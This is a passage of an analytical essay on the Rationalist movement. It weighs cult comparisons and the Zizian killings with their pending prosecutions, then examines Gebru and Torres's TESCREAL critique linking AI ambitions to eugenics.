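The Rationalists have a founding text and a famous teacher, and since 2011 some have gathered each winter for a Secular Solstice, with songs about humanity surviving in a dark universe. Comparing the movement to a religion helps explain why it means so much to its members. The comparison can't show that they are wrong about AI, because physicists who warned of nuclear war were also predicting an apocalypse. Epstein's criticism works only if the danger from AI is fantastical, which is the point in dispute.

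Rationalists also give their prophecies probabilities and revise them. This difference is real but smaller than it seems, since religious groups have often set new dates after the world failed to end. A better test is whether believers become less worried when the evidence goes against them, as Alexander modestly did after the 2022 forecasting tournament.

### Whether the movement is a high-control group

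Spencer Greenberg said on his podcast, Clearer Thinking, that people associate perhaps five to ten traits with cults and start to call a group "culty" when it has three or four, often without distinguishing it from a group that has them all. The International Cultic Studies Association publishes a longer checklist, which it doesn't intend as a scoring system. The table applies eight of the checklist's main features, in simplified form, to the movement and to Leverage.

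| Feature | The movement as a whole | Leverage in its last years |
|---|---|---|
| Unquestioning commitment to a leader | No. Yudkowsky has great prestige, but many members disagree with him | Partly. Many thought Anders one of the world's best theorists |
| A leader who answers to nobody | No. There is no single leader | Mostly. Anders could restructure it without warning |
| Suppression of dissent | Mostly no. LessWrong publishes the movement's critics | Yes. Staff agreed to publish almost nothing without permission |
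| Mind-altering practices | In some circles | Yes |
| Control over members' daily lives | No | Partly, through jobs, housing and visas |
| A special mission to save the world | Common | Yes |
| Pressure to cut outside ties | Not in general | In at least one group, and many ties faded anyway |
| Members live and socialise together | Mainly in the Bay Area | Yes, for about half |

The movement shares Leverage's sense of mission but has no comparable means of control. Most people in it are readers who have never attended a meetup. Yudkowsky does not run LessWrong or Lighthaven, and according to Brennan, he discourages isolation and surrounds himself with people who disagree with him. He warned in a 2007 essay, *Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult*, that any group with a noble aim will drift towards cultishness unless its members resist.

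LessWrong hosted the arguments over Curzi's essay, Taylor's accusations and CFAR's failures, which a high-control group would have tried to suppress. But hosting criticism doesn't make it safe to criticise, and Taylor says she kept quiet for years out of fear. The movement's loose structure best protects the people on its edges, because someone in a Berkeley group house has far more to lose than a reader in Leeds.

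### The missing comparison

One of Brennan's interviewees suspected that Rationalists are no more dysfunctional than anyone else, but that their dysfunction is more interesting. Checking this would require figures for how many people were harmed and how many were at risk, both among Rationalists and in communities of similar age, size and intensity, such as churches, meditation centres or start-ups. Nobody seems to have collected these figures.

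A rough calculation is possible for Taylor's cases. A 2019 review led by the epidemiologist Hannah Jongsma found about 27 new cases of psychotic disorder per 100,000 people a year. Suppose that all five people Taylor described, including herself, became psychotic for the first time between 2017 and 2019. Five cases would be the expected number in a group of:

5 / (3 × 0.00027) ≈ 6,200 people

That is close to the most generous estimate of the whole movement's size, and the circle around MIRI and CFAR was far smaller. Doubling the rate to account for young adults' higher risk still gives about 3,100. The cluster therefore looks too large to be chance, but Taylor does not say that everyone who went into hospital was psychotic. People also notice a cluster first and decide afterwards who belongs to the circle, which makes any cluster look more remarkable. And a high rate wouldn't show that the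 movement made people ill, because the movement could have attracted people who were already vulnerable or who took a lot of psychedelics.

Sexual misconduct is harder still to compare, because most victims never complain to anyone official. When the Association of American Universities surveyed students at 33 universities in 2019, 13% said that since enrolling they had experienced sexual contact through force or when they were unable to consent. Wise's 20 complaints a year can't be compared with that figure, because they include much milder behaviour and nobody knows how many people might have complained to her. An anonymous survey using the same questions would be a much better guide.

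The number of harmful groups is also hard to interpret. Brennan counted half a dozen strange groups over many years, and some of them had done no harm. A commenter on Curzi's essay guessed that about 50 small Rationalist and effective altruist groups existed in 2021. The ratio of these figures, about one in eight, is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share of groups that were harmful.

Rationalists also publish long accounts of their own worst experiences, which makes their failures more visible than those of a church or company that settles complaints in private. But they don't publish everything. More than two years passed between Leverage's collapse and Curzi's essay, and the agreements Leverage's staff had signed helped keep them quiet.

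## The Zizian killings and what they show, 2017–2026

The most serious charge against the movement concerns a small circle around Ziz LaSota, a computer engineer who moved to the Bay Area to join the Rationalists. Between November 2022 and January 2025, six people died in events linked to the circle. Four were outsiders: a landlord, a married couple and a Border Patrol agent. The other two were members. The landlord shot Emma Borhanian, and Ophelia Bauckholt died in a gunfight with federal agents.

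No jury has yet heard any of the murder cases. The people the press calls Zizians reject the name and say they have no leader and aren't a group. The Rationalist movement certainly brought many of them together and gave them some of their ideas, but there is much less evidence that those ideas led anyone to kill.

### From the tugboat to the protest

LaSota graduated from the University of Alaska Fairbanks in 2013 and interned at NASA. She was an avid reader of LessWrong and *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, and she came to California hoping to work with Rationalists and effective altruists. Housing was expensive, so in 2017 she began recruiting for a "Rationalist Fleet" of people who would live on boats. They started with sailboats in Berkeley, then bought a Second World War tugboat and sailed it from Alaska to a harbour south of San Francisco. They couldn't maintain it and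 eventually abandoned it. Some moved into trailers and converted lorries.

By then LaSota had fallen out with the movement's institutions. Anna Salamon, CFAR's co-founder, tried to keep her out of a fellowship because of her strange beliefs and her behaviour at earlier events, but a committee overruled Salamon. More staff raised concerns, and CFAR stopped inviting her. LaSota and her associates, most of whom were transgender or non-binary, accused CFAR and MIRI of discriminating against trans women, misusing donors' money and ignoring the suffering of animals. LessWrong's surveys suggest that the movement was not closed to trans women, but they don't show how either organisation treated individuals.

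In November 2019 LaSota, Borhanian and two others protested in robes and masks outside a CFAR event at a retreat centre in Occidental, California. Some attendees felt threatened. A group of children was staying at the same site, and after an emergency call the police wrongly believed that the protesters were armed. Officers arrested all four, then sent in a SWAT team because they had mistaken a maintenance worker for a fifth protester with a hatchet.

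The protesters accused CFAR's staff of lying to the police to provoke an armed response. They also sued Sonoma County, alleging that officers used excessive force, withheld their medication and mocked them for being transgender. The court dismissed the lawsuit. In 2026 one of the four pleaded no contest to minor charges over the protest. That person says they left the circle in 2022, before the violence began, and nobody has linked them to any of the deaths.

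After the protest, an anonymous Rationalist published a warning that called the circle a cult and coined the name "Zizians".

### Six deaths

Curtis Lind kept a boat in the same harbour as the tugboat, and he let several members of the circle live on land he owned in Vallejo, north-east of San Francisco. During the pandemic they allegedly stopped paying rent, and he sued them. After one of them allegedly brandished a knife at him, he began carrying a pistol.

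In November 2022, when Lind was 80, someone called him to the property to fix a water leak. By his account, several people then hit him on the head, stabbed him about 50 times and left him with a sword through his body. He lost sight in one eye. He shot two of them, killing Borhanian, who was 31. Three months earlier, Borhanian had reported that LaSota had drowned in a boating accident, but LaSota was alive.

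Richard and Rita Zajko died of gunshot wounds at their home in Pennsylvania on 31 December 2022. Their daughter Michelle had got to know LaSota that year and bonded with her over Borhanian's death. In January 2023 police searched a Philadelphia hotel room for the weapon, found LaSota there and arrested her for disorderly conduct and interfering with the investigation. She was freed on bail but failed to appear in court that December.

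On 17 January 2025 someone stabbed Lind to death outside his property in Vallejo. He had been due to testify against the people accused of attacking him. Three days later David Maland, a Border Patrol agent, stopped a car in Coventry, Vermont, near the Canadian border. Teresa Youngblut was driving, and her passenger was Bauckholt, a German mathematician who had worked as a trader in New York. Maland and Bauckholt died in the shooting that followed, and Youngblut was wounded.

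Investigators connect these deaths through the people involved. Youngblut had apparently applied for a marriage licence with the man now accused of killing Lind. Michelle Zajko allegedly bought guns that police recovered at the scene in Coventry. These links show that the accused knew one another, but not that anyone planned the killings together.

### Where the cases stand

| Death | Person charged with murder | Position |
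|---|---|---|
| Borhanian, November 2022 | Two of Lind's alleged attackers | Trial set for January 2027 |
| Richard and Rita Zajko, December 2022 | Michelle Zajko | Charged in June 2026, not yet tried |
| Lind, January 2025 | A 22-year-old data scientist | Charged, not yet tried |
| Maland, January 2025 | Teresa Youngblut | Pleaded not guilty; prosecutors seek the death penalty |
| Bauckholt, January 2025 | Nobody | – |

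The Vallejo prosecution is unusual because everyone agrees that Lind fired the shot that killed Borhanian. Prosecutors argue that the defendants are guilty of murder because their attack on Lind provoked him to defend himself. Both have pleaded not guilty. The case has been delayed repeatedly, partly because one of them was unfit to stand trial. In October 2026 a judge added a charge of attempted escape against one defendant, Alexander Leatham. In the separate case over Lind's death, prosecutors allege that the killer wanted to stop him testifying.

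In the newest case, Michelle Zajko has been charged in her parents' killings, three and a half years after their deaths (Ramer, 24 June 2026, *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings*). In an open letter from jail the year before, she had denied killing them. She also faces federal charges in Vermont of making false statements when she bought the guns.

LaSota faces no murder charge. Police arrested her in rural Maryland in February 2025, and a federal grand jury later indicted her for possessing guns and ammunition while a fugitive, a charge that carries up to 15 years in prison. She pleaded not guilty. In March 2026 a judge ordered an assessment of whether she was fit to stand trial, after her lawyer said she couldn't follow the proceedings and had accused the judge of belonging to a crime ring. *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal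 prosecution* (Fenton, 2026) reports that by 12 November she was preparing to represent herself.

### The traffic stop in Vermont

The most detailed dispute is over how the shooting in Coventry began. Federal agents had been watching Youngblut and Bauckholt since 14 January, when a worker at their hotel reported that they were wearing black tactical clothing and that one seemed to be carrying a gun. The pair told agents they were in Vermont to buy property. Prosecutors say that after Maland pulled them over, Youngblut got out and opened fire, and Bauckholt tried to draw a gun.

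Youngblut's lawyer, Steven Barth, challenged the account of the stop in a motion filed in July 2026. In his version, reported in *‘Substantial concerns’* (Keays, 2026), an agent ordered Maland to make a "pretextual" stop, in which officers use a minor violation as a reason to stop someone they suspect of something worse. Documents written afterwards gave immigration concerns as the reason for the stop, but officers had already found that Bauckholt had a valid visa, as *New court filing raises questions about lead-up to fatal shooting* (Elder-Connors, 2026) first reported. Barth says that more than half an hour after the stop, agents decided to pull the two out of the car by force and detain them on suspicion of "alien smuggling". The shooting started after that.

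Barth asked the court to order prosecutors to preserve complete copies of the officers' phones, including their personal ones. He argued that officers involved in shooting two people might have an interest in losing evidence. He had waited 18 months for the government's evidence and received little of it, according to Vermont Business Magazine's *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence* (2026). The US Attorney's office declined to comment on the motion and said it would respond in court.

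Judge Christina Reiss has sided fully with neither party. On 22 July she denied the defence a hearing on changing how officials screen records (Keays, 2026, *Judge denies Youngblut's bid to change record screening*). But on 28 September, at the first hearing in over a year, she told the lawyers she was unwilling to leave the sharing of evidence unsupervised. She wanted a timetable for motions and scheduled another hearing for 23 November (Keays, 2026, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*).

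Even if Barth is right about the stop, that wouldn't by itself excuse shooting an agent. It could affect what evidence a jury hears, how much jurors believe the officers and whether they would vote for a death sentence. It also matters to anyone who blames the killing on ideology. A driver who steps out and starts shooting might be acting on a plan or a principle, but panic is a simpler explanation if armed agents were about to drag her from the car.

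### Never giving in to threats

The best-known idea of LaSota's circle came from timeless decision theory and the Rationalist argument that nobody gains by blackmailing a person who never gives in. The circle extended this argument to anything its members considered morally wrong, including ordinary social norms.

The argument doesn't extend that far. A blackmailer threatens to do something he would rather not do, such as publishing photographs that are worth more to him as a secret. But a landlord who sues for unpaid rent wants the money or the property back, so a tenant's reputation for never yielding doesn't remove his reason to sue.

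A policy of fighting back also works only on people who know about it. Let p be the chance that it makes the other side back off. Let L be the cost of giving in, including any later threats that this encourages, and let F be the cost of a fight. Someone who always gives in loses L, and someone who always fights loses F whenever the other side doesn't back off. Fighting is the better policy only if:

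(1 − p) × F < L, so p > 1 − L / F

Suppose that a tenant owes $20,000 and that a violent fight would cost the equivalent of $2 million, a low price for risking death or life in prison. Then p must be more than:

1 − 20,000 / 2,000,000 = 0.99

The tenant should fight only if the landlord is more than 99% certain to back down. A police officer at a traffic stop who has never heard of the policy has no chance of being deterred by it. Applied carefully, timeless decision theory recommends paying the rent and not fighting the officer.

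The theory may still have had some influence, since people can act on a bad version of an idea. But nobody outside the circle knows whether any of the accused had it in mind when the violence started.

### Two selves in one brain

LaSota claimed that each hemisphere of the brain can be a separate self, with its own gender and interests, and that either self may be good or evil. Rationalists often describe the mind as a set of parts that want different things. CFAR taught an exercise in which participants argued both sides of a conflict between two of their motives until they could reconcile them. This was mainly a way of noticing mixed feelings, much as people say that part of them wants to stay in bed.

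LaSota described the parts as two people, one in each hemisphere of the brain, and added the genders and moral labels. Surgeons have sometimes treated severe epilepsy by cutting the bundle of nerves that joins the hemispheres, and a few of these patients have found one hand undoing what the other has done. In everyone else the bundle is intact and the hemispheres share information constantly. No research supports the idea that the hemispheres have different genders or that one is evil.

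The circle also practised "debucketing", which resembles a CFAR idea. CFAR used the term "bucket error" for treating two separate questions as one. For example, a student may be unable to admit that his essay is bad because he treats "is this essay bad?" and "am I stupid?" as the same question. Separating them lets him face the unwelcome fact and fix the essay. LaSota's circle instead used debucketing to free people from social constraints so that they could pursue their moral ideals, though some such constraints stop people from hurting one another.

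LaSota also flattered her audience by writing that trans women were uniquely suited to AI safety research. A CFAR employee said LaSota sought out clever trans women who were isolated, vulnerable and often autistic. LaSota denies that her friends are a cult.

### Sleep and animals

Dolphins and some birds sleep with one half of the brain at a time. Members of the circle said people could learn to do this too, and that it would "jailbreak" the mind and strengthen their commitment. In practice it meant going without sleep. Rationalists such as Gwern had long experimented on themselves, but the belief in half-brain sleep and its purpose came from the circle.

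They judged the results in a way that broke the movement's most basic rule. One member died by suicide in 2018, and an anonymous Rationalist blamed the sleep practice. LaSota wrote that the member hadn't done it correctly. In a discussion with Salamon, she also treated the death as proof that the technique was powerful. If a death can show either that the person did it wrong or that the method works very well, no result can count against the method. Yudkowsky's 2007 test was designed to catch beliefs of this kind. Lack of sleep also makes people suspicious and impairs their judgement, so the practice weakened the judgement that might have led them to stop.

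Their veganism began closer to mainstream opinion. Effective altruists commonly argue that animals' suffering matters, and many give up meat or pay for campaigns against factory farming, but they usually weigh this cause against others. The circle instead treated eating meat as a grave crime against sentient beings and attacked MIRI for trying to build a friendly AI while neglecting animals. Its members combined this with anarchism, which owes little to the Rationalists.

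Someone who sees meat-eaters as accomplices to mass killing will have a low opinion of nearly everyone, including landlords, parents and police. This could make violence easier to justify. But vegans have held similar views for decades, and very few of them have hurt anyone.

The circle also took the idea of "heroic responsibility" directly from Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel. Harry believes that a person who sees a problem must make sure it is solved, and that telling a teacher isn't enough. In the novel this is a rebuke to people who hide behind procedure. For people who already think that every institution is corrupt, it removes the last reason to leave a matter to somebody else. The circle adopted the idea but ignored a warning Yudkowsky had given in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, a 2008 essay in the Sequences. He argued that human brains are good at inventing noble reasons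 for selfish acts, so people who find themselves reasoning towards a harmful act for the greater good should distrust the reasoning.

### The case for blaming the movement

Critics begin with recruitment. LaSota came to California because of the movement and looked for followers among its members. Bauckholt became interested in Rationalism after attending a CFAR event in 2019. The man accused of killing Lind dictated a letter to Yudkowsky from jail, saying he had once been a follower. Yudkowsky refused to read it, saying, "Audience should not be a reward for crime." Without LessWrong and CFAR, these people would probably never have met.

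Recruitment also explains why the members had all read the same essays, so their shared reading is weak evidence about motive. If a group recruits from a chess club, its members will own chess books whether or not chess influenced what they did later. To show that the essays mattered, a critic needs to point to an action that the essays make more likely and that ordinary motives don't explain equally well.

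The habit of acting on strange conclusions, which Brennan blames for some of the harm in other groups, is a better candidate. The circle took this habit to an extreme. The movement plausibly attracted people who had it, praised them for it and made them easier for a confident person to lead.

CFAR also had a chance to act earlier. Salamon saw something wrong with LaSota and tried to exclude her, but Salamon's colleagues let her in. This gave LaSota more standing and more contacts among the people she was trying to recruit.

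### The case against

By the time of the first death, the circle had been at odds with the movement for at least three years. CFAR had stopped inviting LaSota, she had protested outside its event, and a Rationalist had publicly warned others about her. Salamon has since compared the circle's beliefs to those of a doomsday cult. The letter to Yudkowsky also supports the defence, because its writer said he no longer followed Yudkowsky.

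The alleged motives are poor evidence of Rationalist influence too. Lind was in a dispute with his tenants, and prosecutors say he was later killed to keep him from testifying. Maland was killed after he stopped a car. Nobody has publicly established why the Zajkos were killed. None of the four outsiders worked on AI, and none of the killings could have made a superintelligence safer or less likely. If fear of AI had driven the violence, the victims would more likely have been people building it.

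A defender of the decision-theory explanation can answer that two of the three confrontations, with a landlord and with federal agents, fit the circle's creed because other people would have given way. But people who have never heard of decision theory also attack landlords and shoot at police, and the Vermont confrontation with the agents fits the creed only if the prosecutors' account of the stop is right.

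Isolation probably contributed more to the killings than any single doctrine. Bauckholt cut off her friends in the autumn of 2023, and Youngblut did the same in May 2024, so neither had many people left who could tell them that they were in danger. Life at Leverage Research was similarly intense, and several of its staff suffered badly, but nobody there killed anyone. Leverage had an office, donors and a reputation to protect, while LaSota's circle, with its aliases, guns and outstanding arrest warrants, had less to lose after each new conflict with the authorities.

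Exclusion may have worsened the circle's isolation. The warning protected other Rationalists, but it also separated the circle from the people best able to argue with it using its own ideas and terms. But CFAR could hardly have kept inviting someone who frightened its participants, and there is no sign that LaSota would have listened.

Many Rationalists put most of the blame on LaSota's personality. This is the most natural explanation for a group that formed around one person's blog and theories, but it depends on her having controlled the group, which she and her friends deny. Prosecutors haven't accused her of ordering any of the killings. If the accused acted on their own, the claim that one bad leader corrupted them is weaker, and it is harder to explain why several people from the same small scene allegedly turned to violence.

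The movement can fairly be blamed for some of what happened before the violence. It taught lonely and gifted young people that the fate of the world might depend on them, and CFAR ignored its own co-founder's warning about one of them. Blaming it for the killings would require evidence of what the killers were thinking. The first murder trial, in Vallejo in January 2027, may supply some, but the jury will be deciding who attacked an old man over a rent dispute, and prosecutors don't need to prove that rationalist ideas influenced the attackers.

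## The TESCREAL critique and the charge of eugenics, 2023–2026

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that Rationalism is one of seven ideologies that grew out of eugenics and now drive the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that could do any mental task a person can. In 2023 they named the group TESCREAL, after the ideologies' initials. Their charge is broader than the ones about cults and killings. It concerns what Rationalists believe and where those beliefs came from, so pointing out that most Rationalists have never hurt anyone doesn't answer it.

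Gebru left Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models, and later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). According to TIME, the institute also studies the poorly paid workers on whom the technology industry depends. Torres spent about a decade in the movements before turning against them. Their paper, *The TESCREAL bundle*, appeared in the journal First Monday in April 2024. It argues in four steps:

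1. The seven ideologies share people and origins.
2. They descend from twentieth-century eugenics.
3. They drive the pursuit of AGI.
4. That pursuit harms people now while promising a distant utopia.

### Seven ideologies and their members

The table draws on a guide to the paper by Globaia.

| Ideology | Central idea | Some of the people linked to it |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to become cleverer, healthier and eventually "posthuman" | Julian Huxley, Nick Bostrom |
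| Extropianism | Intelligence and order can grow without limit, guided by free markets | Max More, Bostrom, Yudkowsky |
| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will soon transform the world beyond recognition | Ray Kurzweil, Yudkowsky |
| Cosmism | Posthuman minds should spread through the universe and re-engineer it | Ben Goertzel |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better, and AI matters enormously | Yudkowsky, Scott Alexander, Jaan Tallinn |
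| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good | William MacAskill, Bostrom |
| Longtermism | Shaping the far future matters more than almost anything else | Bostrom, MacAskill |

The evidence for the first step is mostly shared membership, and it is good in the case of the leaders. Bostrom appears four times and Yudkowsky three. Rationalism also has roots among the Extropians.

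It is less clear how many ordinary members the label fits, partly because Torres has defined it in two ways. Torres's June 2023 Truthdig essay, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, first describes a TESCREAList as someone who endorses most or all of the ideologies in the bundle, and later as anyone linked to more than one of them. A LessWrong reader who gives money to malaria charities fits the second definition but may not fit the first. About a quarter of respondents to LessWrong's 2024 survey would fit the second definition simply because they also called themselves effective altruists.

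Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, mocked the idea that he was in league with cosmists, saying "I've never in my life met a cosmist". Cosmism does look like padding, since the guide names only one cosmist, Goertzel, who published *A Cosmist Manifesto* in 2010. But there is a real connection, because Goertzel was once the Singularity Institute's director of research.

### The line from eugenics

Gebru and Torres distinguish two waves of eugenics, according to Jaiswal's (2025) summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, *The TESCREAL Bundle*. The first began with the Victorian scientist Francis Galton. Its supporters wanted people with desirable traits to have more children and people they considered unfit to have fewer. The second began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering raised the possibility of improving people within a single generation. Gebru and Torres place the TESCREAL ideologies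 in this second wave.

Transhumanism links the two waves. The biologist Julian Huxley, president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, popularised the word in 1957. Modern transhumanists founded Extropianism, and Rationalism came partly from that movement. The facts behind this argument from descent are correct.

But "eugenics" covers very different practices. American states forcibly sterilised more than 60,000 people in the twentieth century. Torres calls transhumanism "liberal eugenics", a philosophers' term for enhancement that people choose for themselves or their children. On a broad reading, that could include a couple screening their embryos for a fatal disease. Most people condemn the sterilisations because the state forced them on people, and using the same word for voluntary choices extends that condemnation to cases where it may not apply.

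Gebru and Torres answer that the old contempt for supposedly inferior people has survived. Their evidence for this is mainly quotations from individuals:

- In 1996 Bostrom wrote on the Extropians' list that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur. He apologised in 2023 and said the email had never represented his views. Torres objects that he didn't retract the claim about intelligence.
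- In 2002 Bostrom listed "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children, among the existential risks.
- The Centre for Effective Altruism tested a way of scoring people partly by IQ, in which a person of average intelligence would lose points.
- Leading Rationalists have cited Charles Murray approvingly and shown what Gebru and Torres consider an obsession with IQ.

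Only the last of these is directly about Rationalism. It has some support, since LessWrong's surveys ask members for their IQ, and Alexander wrote privately in 2014 that claims of genetic differences between races were probably partly correct. But an interest in IQ is weaker evidence than a belief about race. Alfred Binet devised the first practical intelligence test in 1905 to find French schoolchildren who needed extra help, and eugenicists took it up later.

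Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics* says that racist and classist attitudes are "all over" longtermist writing and the longtermist community. Its collection of quotations can't establish that, because it leaves out the people who said nothing of the kind. The quotations do show that some of the movement's most influential people held or tolerated such views, which matters because the movement follows its best-known writers closely.

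In *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, Torres (2025) also applies the charge to Yudkowsky and Soares's bestseller, accusing the pair of hiding a radical transhumanist agenda behind concern about AI safety. Yudkowsky has written openly in favour of transhumanism since the 1990s, though many of the book's readers may not know this. His hopes for the future also have no bearing on whether a superintelligence would kill everyone.

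### What drives the race to AGI

For the third step, Gebru and Torres point to the beliefs of founders and donors. Investors close to the movement did help DeepMind and Anthropic get started. Goertzel, who popularised the term "artificial general intelligence", co-edited the first book on the subject and wanted to create an AGI that would surpass humans. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, its page about the paper, DAIR asks how AGI became such a dominant goal.

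Gebru and Torres don't claim that everyone working on AGI shares the ideology, and they accept that many of these people don't know how close they are to it. In Truthdig, Torres grants that Microsoft and Google want to make money, but calls the ideology "no less integral". Nobody has measured the two motives, and ideology would be hard to separate from profit at a company that expects AGI to be the most profitable product in history.

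The goal is also older than the bundle, which Torres dates from the late 1980s. The scientists who planned the first AI workshop, at Dartmouth College in 1956, hoped that machines could simulate every feature of intelligence. In 1965 the economist Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The philosopher Seth Lazar calls the TESCREAL account "highly polemical" and says it leaves out many other strands of AI's history. Torres replied that being polemical is "in the eye of the beholder", which doesn't answer the point about omitted history.

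The movement therefore seems to have revived an old ambition when few investors would fund it. That role is substantial, but smaller than the one Gebru and Torres describe.

### Harm now, paradise later

Jaiswal's summary lists four kinds of harm the paper attributes to the race. Companies build "unscoped" systems, which have no defined purpose. They use enormous amounts of energy and data. They describe AI as if it were a person, which makes it easier to avoid responsibility for what it does. They also present themselves as safety organisations while selling unsafe products.

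The first harm is the most original part of the paper. Engineers can test a program that reads chest X-rays by comparing its answers with doctors' diagnoses. Nobody can write a complete set of tests for a chatbot sold as useful for everything, so nobody can say which uses are safe. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build well-defined systems with limited purposes. Their case for this doesn't depend on the eugenics argument or its claims about Julian Huxley and IQ. But following their advice would mean giving up general-purpose models.

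The promise of utopia rests on doctrine, mainly longtermism. Torres quotes a calculation by Bostrom, who supposed that the future might contain 10⁵² lives, most of them digital, and gave this only a 1% chance of being right. He then considered reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻²⁰:

0.01 × 10⁵² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives

Bostrom put the answer at a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰, but these numbers give a result ten billion times larger. On either figure, a tiny reduction in risk is worth more than the lives of everyone now alive. Torres fears that people who accept these calculations will neglect or harm the living for the sake of people who may never exist.

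In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan replies that hardly anyone works on AI for this reason. The people who worry about AI think the danger is large and close. Someone who sees a 10% chance that it will kill all 8 billion people alive expects 800 million deaths, which is enough to take the risk seriously without counting any digital descendants. Brennan concludes that Torres and the longtermists mainly disagree about facts, and adds that philosophers treat calculations like Bostrom's as paradoxes to solve. But Brennan concedes that Rationalists' willingness to act on strange conclusions is dangerous.

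Brennan is less fair when attacking Torres's vision of the future. Torres has called for slowing or halting technological innovation, and Brennan asks what would then happen to premature babies who need machines to survive. That is a good question for Torres, but it doesn't address the paper's argument about untestable systems.

### People who want opposite things

Critics of the paper question the usefulness of a category that includes both Yudkowsky and Marc Andreessen. Yudkowsky wants to halt the development of superintelligence, whereas Andreessen thinks that delaying AI will cause deaths and wants companies to build it faster.

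Torres answers that the two are arguing within one worldview. Both expect advanced technology to bring a magnificent future, and they disagree about whether AI will deliver it or kill everyone first. Andreessen put "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile for a time. Brennan partly agrees, and compares them to Republicans and Democrats. A medieval peasant would notice that both parties believe in elections and free speech, and would need a name for what they share. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds aren't unique and that the future will soon become very strange.

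This makes the label useful for explaining a conversation to an outsider, but much less so for predicting what anyone will do, because the shared assumptions lead some people to build AGI and others to campaign for a ban. Brennan says Torres often treats a person who accepts one of the ideas as if they accepted them all. An effective altruist can fear AI without wanting to live for ever or colonise space. On policy, Torres is closer to Yudkowsky than to Andreessen, since Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one.

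### Whether ancestry matters

The blog post *Against TESCREALISM* accuses Torres of the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging an idea by its origin. It argues that by this reasoning, anyone whose great-great-grandfather was a eugenicist would be one too. A better example is Galton, the eugenicist who developed the statistical idea of correlation, which researchers now use to detect racial bias in AI.

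*Exploring the Anti-TESCREAL Ideology*, a post on the EA Forum, traces the ancestry of Gebru and Torres's critique, as they did for the ideas they criticize. It argues that their attacks on millenarianism, the belief in a coming perfect age, echo religious and political writing from the early and middle twentieth century. If an idea's ancestry can discredit it, this would count against their critique too.

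The objection succeeds against anyone who rejects Rationalism because of Huxley. Gebru and Torres can reply that they also claim the eugenic attitudes survive today. Rationalism's ancestry can help people decide which attitudes to look for, but the evidence that Rationalists still hold them has to come from the quotations, and there are too few to show this of Rationalists in general.

### The charge of conspiracy theory

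James Hughes, a sociologist who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, have called the TESCREAL thesis a left-wing conspiracy theory. They say it lumps together philosophies with incompatible tenets. Hughes, for example, is a left-wing transhumanist who wants democratic governments to regulate enhancement and make it available to everyone, whereas the Extropians trusted free markets. Hughes and Sennesh were still challenging the acronym in Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025).

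Their comparison to a conspiracy theory is apt in one respect, because people who want AI sooner, people who want it stopped and people who want a six-month pause can all be TESCREALists. Nobody's opinion about AI therefore counts against the theory. But a conspiracy theory normally alleges a secret plan, whereas Gebru and Torres cite published essays and public donations, and say that many participants are unaware of the ideology.

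Their claim that the seven ideologies drive the race to AGI can also be tested. If companies with no connection to those ideologies pursue AGI just as eagerly, the ideologies can't be necessary for the race. DeepSeek appears to be such a company. A Chinese hedge-fund manager founded it in 2023 with the stated aim of building AGI. A defender could answer that DeepSeek was trying to catch up with OpenAI, so the ideologies may still have started the race.

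### The critique in scholarship and the press

*Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites the paper. Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro rely on it more heavily in *Whose Safety?* (November 2026), where they argue that AI safety neglects harm to Black people because of the field's roots in eugenics.

They used language models to sort 69,290 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 by their titles and abstracts. Of the 2,182 papers on AI safety, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. Of the 4,226 on AI ethics, 77 did, or 1.8%. At that rate the safety papers would have included:

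2,182 × 0.018 ≈ 39

The gap is far too large to be chance, but some of it comes from how the papers were sorted. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that their definitions put most work on social bias in the ethics category. They also coded race only in safety and ethics papers, so the study can't show whether safety researchers mention Black people less often than other computer scientists do. If papers on computer vision or faster chips mention Black people just as rarely, a eugenic inheritance specific to AI safety is a poor explanation.

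By 2026, the idea had spread in the press well beyond Gebru and Torres's usual allies. Sammons (2026), in *Meet TESCREAL, Silicon Valley’s New Faith*, tells readers of a Catholic magazine that TESCREAL is a new religion and "an ape of Catholicism". Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know About the Cult*, combines it with neoreaction under the name "technofascism". Her main example is Elon Musk, who shares some of the Rationalists' fears but is not one of them. She reports that some of her colleagues find the acronym off-putting, and repeats Torres's reply that other writers describe the same worldview in different terms. Adam Becker calls it "the ideology of technological salvation" and Douglas Rushkoff calls it "The Mindset". Talking Points Memo used its own abbreviation, ERL, for effective altruism, Rationalism and longtermism, which leaves out the four ideologies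 that have least to do with the people now warning about AI.

In *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, Duran (2026) asks whether the whole apocalyptic story is a marketing scheme. A company may well benefit from telling investors that its product is powerful enough to end the world, but the theory doesn't explain why Yudkowsky asks governments to shut down such companies' main projects.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

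Many researchers in AI ethics think that warnings about extinction draw attention away from people whom AI already harms, such as those denied loans by biased programs. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) reports their explanation that elites worry about extinction because it is the one AI disaster that would affect them too. Silva and Oduro quote Max Tegmark, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, saying that once everyone is extinct, other issues "cease to even matter". His remark shows that he ranks extinction above bias, but not that his warnings make anyone else care less about bias.

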